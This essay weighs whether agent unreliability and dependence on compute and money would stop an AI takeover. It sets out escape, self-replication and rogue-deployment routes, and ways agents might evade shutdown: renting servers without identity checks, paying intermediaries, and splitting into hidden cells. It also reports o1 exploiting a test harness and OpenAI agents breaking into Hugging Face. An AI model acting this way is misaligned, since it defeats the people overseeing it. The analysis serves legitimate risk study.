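# Would autonomous AI agents get stuck or run out of resources? What agent reliability implies for AI takeover scenarios

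## What agents are, how they fail, and what a takeover would ask of them

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most accounts of how it might happen involve AI agents. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop to pursue a goal. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. People who have watched agents work often find a takeover hard to believe, because they have seen an agent try the same rejected password over and over, or stop in the middle of a job because its account ran out of credit.

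Those who warn of takeover mostly have a different agent in mind. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says that if AI enters a feedback loop of speeding up its own development, she expects the resulting systems to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls his timeline for an overthrow an outlier and reports that most of the AI safety community puts such risks a few years away.

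What agents can do now is a different question from what the agents in takeover scenarios could do, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent stuck at a login page is good evidence about what agents can do now. How relevant it is to a takeover scenario depends on whether the cause of the failure fades as models improve, and on whether the scenario requires the agent to get past a login page at all.

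### One task, step by step

Suppose a small museum asks an agent to move 4,000 catalogue entries from its old website to a new one, leave out any entry marked private, and build a timeline of the collection.

The core of the agent is the model, a very large set of numbers called weights. The model takes in text and produces more text, and by itself it does nothing else. Producing that text takes powerful chips, and the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it, is called inference compute. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware could run the model. The museum has neither, so it rents the model from a company that keeps the weights in a data centre and charges by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word.

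The museum has a scaffold, which is the software around the model. The scaffold gives the model tools (here a web browser, a place to run code and some file storage), stores its notes and runs the loop. On the first turn, it sends the model the museum's instructions and a list of the tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to open the old site's login page. The scaffold opens the page and adds its contents to the text. On the next turn, the scaffold sends all of this back to the model, which asks to enter the password. In later turns, the agent downloads the entries, writes a short program to convert them, runs it, uploads the results and compares the number of entries on the two sites. The whole job might take several hundred turns.

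Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, set this loop out formally. At step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ, which covers only part of the true state of the world. It then updates its memory:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the old memory, Zₜ₋₁ is the previous reasoning, Eₜ₋₁ is the feedback from the last action, and μ is whatever rule combines them. The model samples a plan Zₜ from a probability distribution based on the memory and the observation, then samples an action Aₜ from one based on the plan and the memory. Because of this sampling, the same agent in the same position may act differently on a second attempt.

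In the museum's case, the memory is mostly the running text that the scaffold sends to the model on each turn. A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. When the running text exceeds that limit, the scaffold has to cut or summarise earlier turns, or the agent has to look things up in files it saved earlier.

### Five ways the job can go wrong

The simplest failure is repeating an action that has already failed. The old site rejects the password, which expired last month. A good agent reads the error message and asks the museum for a new password, while a worse agent keeps entering the expired one. Arunkumar and colleagues list infinite loops among the field's open problems. They note that the controlling software determines when an agent can loop and where checks or requests for human help occur. Software that halts the agent after three identical actions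 would fix this case without changing the model.

An error that doesn't crash the program is harder to catch. The museum writes 3 April 1921 as 3/4/1921, and the agent's conversion program reads it as 4 March. The upload succeeds and the number of entries matches, but the timeline is wrong because the agent built it on wrong dates. This is where the partial observation in the formal loop matters, because the agent checked the number of entries and not the dates. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes long jobs as brittle because errors accumulate from one tool to the next, and says that one unrecovered error could derail an entire run in earlier agents. The more steps a job has, the more chances there are for this to happen.

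The agent can also forget its instructions. By the four-hundredth turn, the scaffold has replaced the early turns with a summary that omits the instruction about private entries. The agent publishes them, along with the home addresses of several donors. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to memory kept only in the context window. They propose a persistent workspace of files, logs and reusable procedures, where the agent can reread what the museum asked for. They still list memory and reliability over long tasks among the open challenges.

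An agent can also be blocked from outside, even when it has made no mistake. The new site's host might text a security code to the curator's phone or cut the connection after a burst of uploads, or the curator might get scared and revoke the agent's access. Clearer reasoning won't give the agent the code, but it may help the agent find another way in, permitted or not.

Finally, the agent can exhaust its budget of tokens, money or time. At entry 2,900 the museum's credit runs out and the company's machines stop responding to requests, so the loop ends. Heavy use of agents is expensive. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own use of agents, puts the median researcher's daily usage in October at $2,400 at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000.

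Better models and scaffolds should make agents less likely to repeat themselves, miss errors or lose track of the task, because these are faults in the agent's own behaviour. Blocks and budgets depend on other people, so a more capable agent gets past them only if it can persuade someone, earn money, find a loophole or break into a system. Sceptics of takeover appeal to both kinds of problem, and each needs a separate answer.

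### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how demanding a task agents can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to work on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives an agent six independent runs at each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

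An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

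Time horizons have grown quickly, and in 2026 the longest ones exceeded what METR's task suite could measure reliably. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. An interval this wide is expected when a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, because too few failures remain to estimate the horizon precisely. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them were 8 hours or longer. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

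METR has since revised the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, introduces much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as saying that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand and need some caution. The same update found models much weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff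 considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a time horizon measured at 50% success does not address reliability at all. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview according to the chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects the trend at high reliability to look similar. Also, the same proportional increase in horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much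 easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The tasks also leave out much of what stopped the museum's agent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: few of the tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, very few punish mistakes, and none involve other agents. METR's staff also restart runs when the test infrastructure breaks, and they check whether the model had enough tokens. This is sensible for measuring ability, but it means that a long horizon is evidence that an agent can avoid repeating itself, missing its own errors and losing track of the task, and only weak evidence that it can cope with being blocked or manage a budget.

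Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. This probably cannot fully explain Naam's gaps, which are 33-fold and 41-fold, although he compares real work with an extrapolation of METR's trend rather than a measured horizon.

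Both sets of numbers can be right. Agents can now finish some very long tasks when the goal is clear and a machine can check the result, but they still fail at many ordinary half-day tasks inside the companies that build them.

### Three routes to takeover

Takeover scenarios differ in where the agents run and who keeps them running, and this largely decides which failures matter.

In the escape route, an agent copies its weights out of its developer's data centre, or starts from an open-weight model that anyone can download. It then self-replicates, setting up working copies of itself on other machines, and supports them with money or computing power that it earns or steals. The agent must keep running for months with nobody to restart it, pay its bills or unlock its accounts. The sceptic's objection fits this route best, because all five failures apply. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded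 on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a model on its hardware. This suggests that an escaped agent might struggle to run its own copies, but only loosely, since it could use ready-made software.

Agents could also stay inside the developer's systems. A company that already runs many agents on its own research might not notice some of them using its computers for their own ends, such as weakening safety work or shaping the next model's training. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, whether they have escaped or are still inside the developer's systems. Agents that stay inside would have to do consequential work while hiding it from the people who supply their resources. The developer pays for the chips, and its staff may even restart a stuck run because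 they mistake it for ordinary work. Detection is therefore a greater danger to these agents than getting stuck or running out of resources, and a clumsy error could expose them.

In the remaining route, companies, governments and armed forces hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that do the work well or cheaply, until people can no longer take those decisions back. Nobody has to be deceived about where the systems are. They must be useful enough that people go on supplying them, and they must pursue aims that conflict with human wishes once they hold enough power. Such systems could get stuck every day and still keep running, because their users would reset the password and top up the credit, as the museum would.

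Different takeover routes require different levels of reliability, and a scenario can move from one route to another. Agents running inside an AI developer might copy their weights out only after securing money and computers elsewhere. They would then avoid having to start without resources, which is what makes escape look so unlikely.

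## The case that agents would break down or run out of resources

Sceptics argue that a takeover could fail because agents make mistakes, or because they depend on people for money and computing power. Either problem could be enough to stop a takeover, even if agents overcame the other.

Both arguments are compatible with AI being a lasting technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet and accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. *The bullseye framework* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, accepts that many people may die before anyone makes AI safe. But all three writers doubt that an AI system could defeat humanity.

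### The argument from errors

1. A takeover would take many steps, and some of them would require trial and error in the real world.
2. Agents have become capable faster than they have become reliable.
3. A takeover is an unfamiliar task, with opponents and no chance to practise, so flaws that training left in place would matter there.
4. A failed attempt would alert people, who would make the next attempt harder.

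If all four are true, an agent that attempted a takeover would very probably fail, and later agents would start from a worse position.

In the best-known argument about long plans, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that a small chance of error at each step becomes near-certain failure over enough steps. titotal adds that greater intelligence might not help, because some problems are beyond calculation. Solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for even a few atoms would take more units of memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead and run experiments to check whether they are good enough. Other problems lack the necessary information, such as guessing a stranger's password on the first attempt from their chat logs. titotal believes that every plan for world domination contains steps like these, so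 an agent would have to experiment, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives people something to notice.

How much experimenting a takeover requires depends on the plan. titotal mainly criticizes a scenario in which an AI designs proteins that assemble into microscopic factories, which would involve a lot of new science. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, leaves out the new science. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible and that AI systems can improve themselves only a little and manipulate people no better than the best human con artist. The essay argues that AI would still be dangerous because of its speed, memory and planning, and predicts that a hostile system would start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet.

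A sceptic can rightly answer that these steps also depend on facts an agent cannot work out in advance, such as which official takes bribes. But an agent can try many passwords on many accounts and lose little when one fails. The premise about long plans is strongest for steps an agent can attempt only once or cannot attempt unnoticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI can do and what it does dependably. They attribute it to the harm mistakes can do while a system is learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its losses did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved in a loop, in which better driving allowed companies to collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could expand each round of testing. Mistakes in booking travel or answering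 customers are much less dangerous than mistakes in driving, but they are still expensive enough to make it hard for agents to learn on the job.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla for about five years, measures reliability in nines. 90% is one nine and 99% is two. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that he thinks Tesla got through two or three while he was there.

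Agents have also become more reliable. OpenAI's estimate of their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. If each additional nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, for example) takes the same amount of work, each round of that work makes errors ten times rarer, which would make long plans much more feasible. Sceptics usually reply that companies measure success where it is easy to check. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence of whether it could practise law. A Princeton group has since tried to measure reliability separately from capability. The objection about exams does not rule out OpenAI's figures, because they come from real work, but a success rate of 46% is still far below one nine (90%).

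titotal's main contribution is the premise about unfamiliar tasks. All complex software has bugs, and all people and animals have mental flaws, so he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, to have flaws too. Developers will remove the flaws that hurt performance on the work they care about, but other flaws can survive. Bobby Fischer, for example, could keep believing in wild conspiracies because the belief didn't affect his chess. Developers do not build AI to conquer the planet, so titotal expects an AGI to be especially flawed at that.

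An agent could try to correct its own flaws, but it would have to use flawed reasoning to do so. titotal's example is a reasoner that is almost completely certain that the earth is flat. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a belief B after seeing evidence E:

P(B | E) = P(E | B) P(B) / [P(E | B) P(B) + P(E | not B) P(not B)]

If P(B) is 1, then P(not B) is 0, and P(B) stays at 1 after any evidence that B does not rule out completely. A reasoner certain that the earth is flat explains each photograph of a round earth by a larger conspiracy. The example is extreme, since a reasoner that started out 99% certain would change its mind after enough photographs. It shows that self-correction can fail, but not how often it would.

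Taking over may also be a more familiar task than titotal supposes. Erich, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that companies will want AI that is good at strategy, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations. He thought controlling humanity has much more in common with running a multinational than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Nintil likewise notes that a system could be dangerous without being able to write poetry or fold clothes, as long as it can compete for resources.

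Another commenter defended titotal by arguing that an agent's chances depend on how capable it is compared with the people and AI systems opposing it, and that one generalist is unlikely to beat the specialists in every field at once. Erich answered that general-purpose models tend to improve at everything together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. His opponent agreed that a general-purpose AI might surpass every human, but still expected specialised AI systems to stay ahead of it. This moves the dispute from flaws to whether the specialised systems would help to stop the generalist, which nobody can assume if those systems might have bad aims of their own.

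The sceptics have a stronger argument about practice. A company can let an agent break into a copy of a network a thousand times, but nobody can give it a copy of the world's governments responding to an attack. The agent could rehearse many parts of a takeover, but its first attempt at the whole would be against people who change their behaviour once they notice it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an agent with poor judgment would ever get the opportunity. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tried to steal them, they expect its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also describe an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect agents trained like this to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real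 world.

An agent might behave well in tests because it is waiting for more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. Tests should catch clumsy agents, but catching a patient agent that understands the test depends on how well developers can detect deception.

titotal expects failed attempts to come early. If several AI systems want incompatible things, each has to worry that a stronger rival will soon appear, which gives it a reason to act before it is ready. Suppose one of them kills ten million people before humans stop it. titotal expects regulation, closer monitoring and more money for safety research to follow. A critic replied that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal's answer was that the more capable one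 would face a harder task, and that humanity wins if the difficulty rises faster than the capability.

But people would have to recognise the failure as an attempted takeover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Bitdefender, a security company, rejected the idea that AI had broken free of robust safety measures and blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly. That criticism may well be fair, but someone who reads the incident this way will want better isolation and may see no reason to worry about the agents.

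### The argument from resources

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They think people can prevent a very capable system from gaining much power. The argument from resources applies this to an agent that has escaped from its developer:

1. A strong model needs expensive hardware, which an escaped agent would have to buy, rent or steal.
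2. Getting and spending money leaves traces.
3. The larger an operation becomes, the easier it is to find and shut down.
4. AI developers and other legitimate users have far more computing power, so a small operation would fall behind them.

An escaped agent must then either stay small and fall behind, or grow until someone finds it.

Much of this argument took shape in the Alignment Forum discussion of a post that argued the opposite. That post, Segerie (2024), *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned about agents that self-replicate, fund themselves and adapt to avoid shutdown. Suppose a suitable chip rents for $1 an hour. An agent that can reliably earn more than that can save up for a second chip and run a copy on it. The copies can do the same, so their number grows exponentially at first. Segerie expected the growth to level off, but he thought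 such agents could become like an endemic virus, because they would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, did not find this threat compelling. He argued that the agents would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to evade attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI developers improve their models, with much less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police too. Ngo agreed that a superintelligence could manage all of this, but he doubted that agents in the broad human range of intelligence, or slightly above it, could.

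The hardware premise is hard to dispute for the strongest models, which participants in the discussion guessed might need eight to twenty servers with eight top-end chips each. But an agent would not have to own the servers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it would be difficult to stop people renting them, and another participant had rented three the week before without any identity check. Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that an agent could also pay people to buy chips in shops, or to set up fake start-ups that order them. Sceptics can reply that governments could change the current rules and require sellers to check who their customers are, though the chips already sold would remain in circulation.

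Ngo conceded that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power with it. One reader of Segerie's post suggested a way around this. Before agents can replicate on their own, a person could start a company that sells an agent's services, rent more and more computing power with the profits, and let the agent learn from its work. The income would be legal. A sceptic might answer that the company would have an owner who can switch the agent off and whom the police can visit. The owner might not want to switch off a profitable agent, but by then the agent would have a human sponsor and would no longer depend on hiding to survive.

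The premise about scale and detection is the most important of the four, and it received the most careful answer. Greenblatt argued that self-replicating agents would have a vast supply of skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down. Wijk then suggested that the agents could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. He did not think this would require superhuman ability. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them.

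Wijk thought that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite difficult, even with a concerted effort, but that limiting their scale was certainly possible. He did not claim that rogue agents could get even 5% of the world's AI chips, and he expected their position to worsen as people took more care over the production of newer chips. He also did not think that being able to survive this way would be enough for a takeover.

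This concession supports most of the sceptics' case, because takeover requires far more than survival. Cells that never communicate are hard to trace from one to the next, but they are also hard to direct towards a common plan, and messages between them would give investigators something to follow. Defenders also have AI. According to Bitdefender, Hugging Face's AI-powered security tools spotted the unusual activity in July. The agents had already got in by then, so this is much stronger evidence that defenders can notice an attack than that they can prevent one.

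Segerie's main reply to the premise about falling behind was that an agent might not need to keep up. If its goal is to clone itself as much as possible, it only has to pay for itself and copy itself. Ngo thought such agents would be annoying but would do very little harm compared with the benefits of AI. Segerie worried that natural selection would gradually make them better at surviving and gaining power. Ngo objected that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed, but expected most of the improvement to come from people publishing better tools for running agents cheaply. Those tools would help rogue agents, but they would also help everyone else.

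Another participant argued that rogue agents might end up with more computing power than the AI developers by stealing it. He suggested that agents that were good enough at hacking might take over most of the machines on the internet. But a theft on that scale would be extremely easy to notice, and many of the stolen machines would be poorly suited to running a large model.

Greenblatt's more serious objection was that people might decide to slow AI development down because it had become too dangerous, and rogue agents wouldn't have to join in. He guessed that powerful rogue AI systems might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on a slowdown could also severely restrict rogue agents. He compared them to North Korea's weapons programme at a time when the United States and China are racing to build something far worse. Greenblatt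 accepted that such coordination would reduce the risk, but suspected that cutting off the agents completely would be considerably harder than slowing the developers down. Rogue agents don't have human employees, who make an ordinary AI project easier to track.

### The weak conclusion and the strong conclusion

Both arguments support the conclusion that present agents could not escape, support themselves and take over the world. Agents that fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks are very unlikely to manage all of that. Many sceptics also conclude that no agent will be able to do it any time soon. This stronger conclusion holds only if the obstacles last, either because agents improve slowly at the things that stop them or because people's defences improve at least as fast as the agents do.

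*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls progress "pretty slow and incremental" and cites the weak results of leading models on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that are easy for humans. That evidence is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve, the best score was 0.5% when the foundation released it in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to how an agent would cope with police and bank managers, but they no longer support the claim that progress is slow.

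titotal suspects that AGI is decades away at the least, but he mentions this only in passing and leaves timelines out of his argument. One reader of *The bullseye framework* still took it as a good case for longer timelines and against particular disaster scenarios, but objected that it offered no scenario in which humanity survives in the long term. This is a little unfair, because the essay contains two. In one of them, AI systems keep rebelling and losing, and after each defeat people monitor them more closely. At the start, titotal supposes, one AI in a billion is capable of world domination. A generation later the odds are still one in a billion, because the extra monitoring has exactly cancelled out the extra computing power. The extra premise is right there in the story, as an assumption. titotal offers the story as an illustration and does not claim that it is likely, but a reader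 who doubts that monitoring would keep pace has no reason to accept the ending.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit, because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment. They expect deployment to take decades, since organisations have to change how they work and are cautious when errors are costly. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around the production line. In the meantime, they argue, people can audit and monitor AI systems and give them access only to what each task requires. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that these controls are enough without alignment, which means getting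 AI systems to have the aims their developers intend.

The argument about deployment is most convincing for hospitals, banks and airlines and least convincing for AI developers, who can use a new model in their own research without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer. OpenAI's researchers already use agents very heavily. A takeover that began inside such a company would start where AI spreads fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper treatment. Their analysis therefore offers no reassurance about armed forces, which might also hand decisions over to AI.

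Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which bears directly on whether an agent could get resources from people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is some evidence against the prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of the same kind because people often give to charity voluntarily. An agent that needed a bank employee to approve a suspicious transfer would be asking the employee to risk their job.

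## The case that capable agents would get past the obstacles

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control), as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he believes that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

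Amodei reasons from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He argues that a swarm that behaved as badly but was more capable could do catastrophic damage, and that capabilities are growing fast. He doesn't predict that agents will do this. Even a botnet across the whole internet would fall short of a takeover, which requires lasting control.

Security specialists were skeptical. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel complaining that such predictions skip the steps from concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, thought seizing the entire internet was nearly impossible because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, the computer scientist Vishal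 Misra says no security engineer would have let OpenAI's test system run. If he is right, the July agents got past weak barriers, which is limited evidence that agents could get past strong ones.

Amodei's window runs from about March to September 2027. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the homeland security secretary relayed a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

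Notch's complaint about missing steps is fair. Six arguments, several of them older than Amodei's warning, go some way towards supplying them.

### Recovering from errors

An error ruins a plan only if the agent fails to notice it or can't repair it, but LeCun's argument about long plans assumes that every error is fatal. People make mistakes constantly and still finish long projects such as building railways. Suppose that a plan has 1,000 steps and each step has a 1% chance of going wrong. An agent that repaired none of its errors would finish about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that repaired nine errors in ten would finish more than a third of the time.

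Takeover scenarios can start with flawed agents. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), agents bungle ordinary tasks in mid-2025. In early 2026 Agent-1, a model from the fictional company OpenBrain, is still bad at simple long tasks, and the scenario compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-1 is useful anyway, because people can split a day's work into small pieces.

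In that example, though, the managers do much of the recovering. People who finish long projects also have colleagues who spot their mistakes and banks that reverse mistaken payments, and an agent acting against human wishes would lose most of this help. It also couldn't undo some errors, such as letting a security team discover an intrusion. Many coups fail even though the plotters can recover from ordinary mistakes as well as anyone.

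### What developers have reason to fix

An agent that gets stuck or loses track of its task is worth less to customers, so developers have a strong reason to fix these failures. If they have methods that work, and if the improvements carry over to a takeover attempt, then today's failures are weak evidence that future agents would fail in the same ways.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, and trains its next model, Agent-2, almost continuously on video games, coding and research. Its successor, Agent-3, gets harder exercises. In one, a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their joint results are. *AI 2027* also assumes that skills carry over between tasks, so the exercises that teach Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also make it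 a good hacker.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a real example of persistence from a 2024 hacking test. OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve a secret from a server that had failed to start. The model found an opening in the test system itself and launched a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the secret. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model to succeed at hard tasks rewards this kind of persistence in general.

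The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that reliability at commercial work would carry over to a takeover, because commercial agents work for people who want them to succeed. When the museum's password expires, the agent's best option is to ask the curator for a new one, and developers will train agents to do that. But an agent can't ask if its plan depends on the curator not finding out. Customers also want agents that respect their permissions, so some of developers' work should make a takeover harder.

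Skills should carry over best to a takeover where somebody already pays for work against an opponent. Companies hire people to test their networks by attacking them, and they can use agents for the same job. Nobody sells the service of running a secret organisation for a year while investigators look for it, and a developer training an agent to do this would wait a year for each result. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain faces a milder version of this problem when it trains Agent-3 to judge which research is worth doing, because feedback is slow and data are scarce. Agents could therefore become very dependable at office work and hacking while remaining poor at the slow, adversarial parts of a takeover.

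### Many copies at once

A company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for, which it can't do with its best employee. The copies can try different approaches at the same time, and all of them can benefit when one succeeds. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day using data that the previous day's version generated, so a lesson from one job can reach every copy by the next morning.

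Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that a large enough population of hostile AIs would threaten civilisation even if none of them were cleverer than a person. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, supposes that around 2036 a company trains the first AI system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the same chips.

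The population in *AI 2027* is far smaller. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million top programmers. Yet they speed up OpenBrain's progress in algorithms only fourfold, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks. A takeover would have its own bottlenecks, such as waiting for a shipment of chips or a reply from a bribed official, and running more copies of an agent could not shorten those waits.

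Copies with the same weights also share the same flaws. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, and a thousand more attempts might not have helped much. Retrying works best when the agent can fail cheaply and without anyone noticing. If a thousand copies tried to get into the same bank, the bank could use what it learned from catching one against the others. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". He was talking about disruption, which can succeed even if only a few of thousands of attempts work. Keeping control afterwards requires the agents to keep succeeding while people respond.

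### Paying for the machines

Every extra copy of an agent needs computing power, and sceptics argue that agents would run out of resources. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Gulf News how an agent might get more. It could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run on that company's hardware, where OpenAI could no longer switch it off. It would either pay for the service itself or run at the expense of people who don't know it is there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by finding money, such as Bitcoin.

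He leaves out some difficult steps. Before the agent can run on someone else's hardware, it has to copy its weights out of OpenAI or make do with an open-weight model. It also needs money to rent its first server before it can use that server to earn any. And the company that rents out the hardware can still cut the agent off, as it can any customer.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the idea of models popping up all over the world is "completely unrealistic", because the smartest ones need massive data centres to run. His objection applies more to a service with millions of users than to a single copy, which participants in the Alignment Forum discussion guessed might need eight to twenty servers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked other people's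 devices, but a swarm of agents always needs a model and computing power. The owner of a commercial model can watch for suspicious activity and cut off access, and an attacker using an open model still has to pay for the computing power. Lee calls this dependence a leash that defenders never had on earlier botnets.

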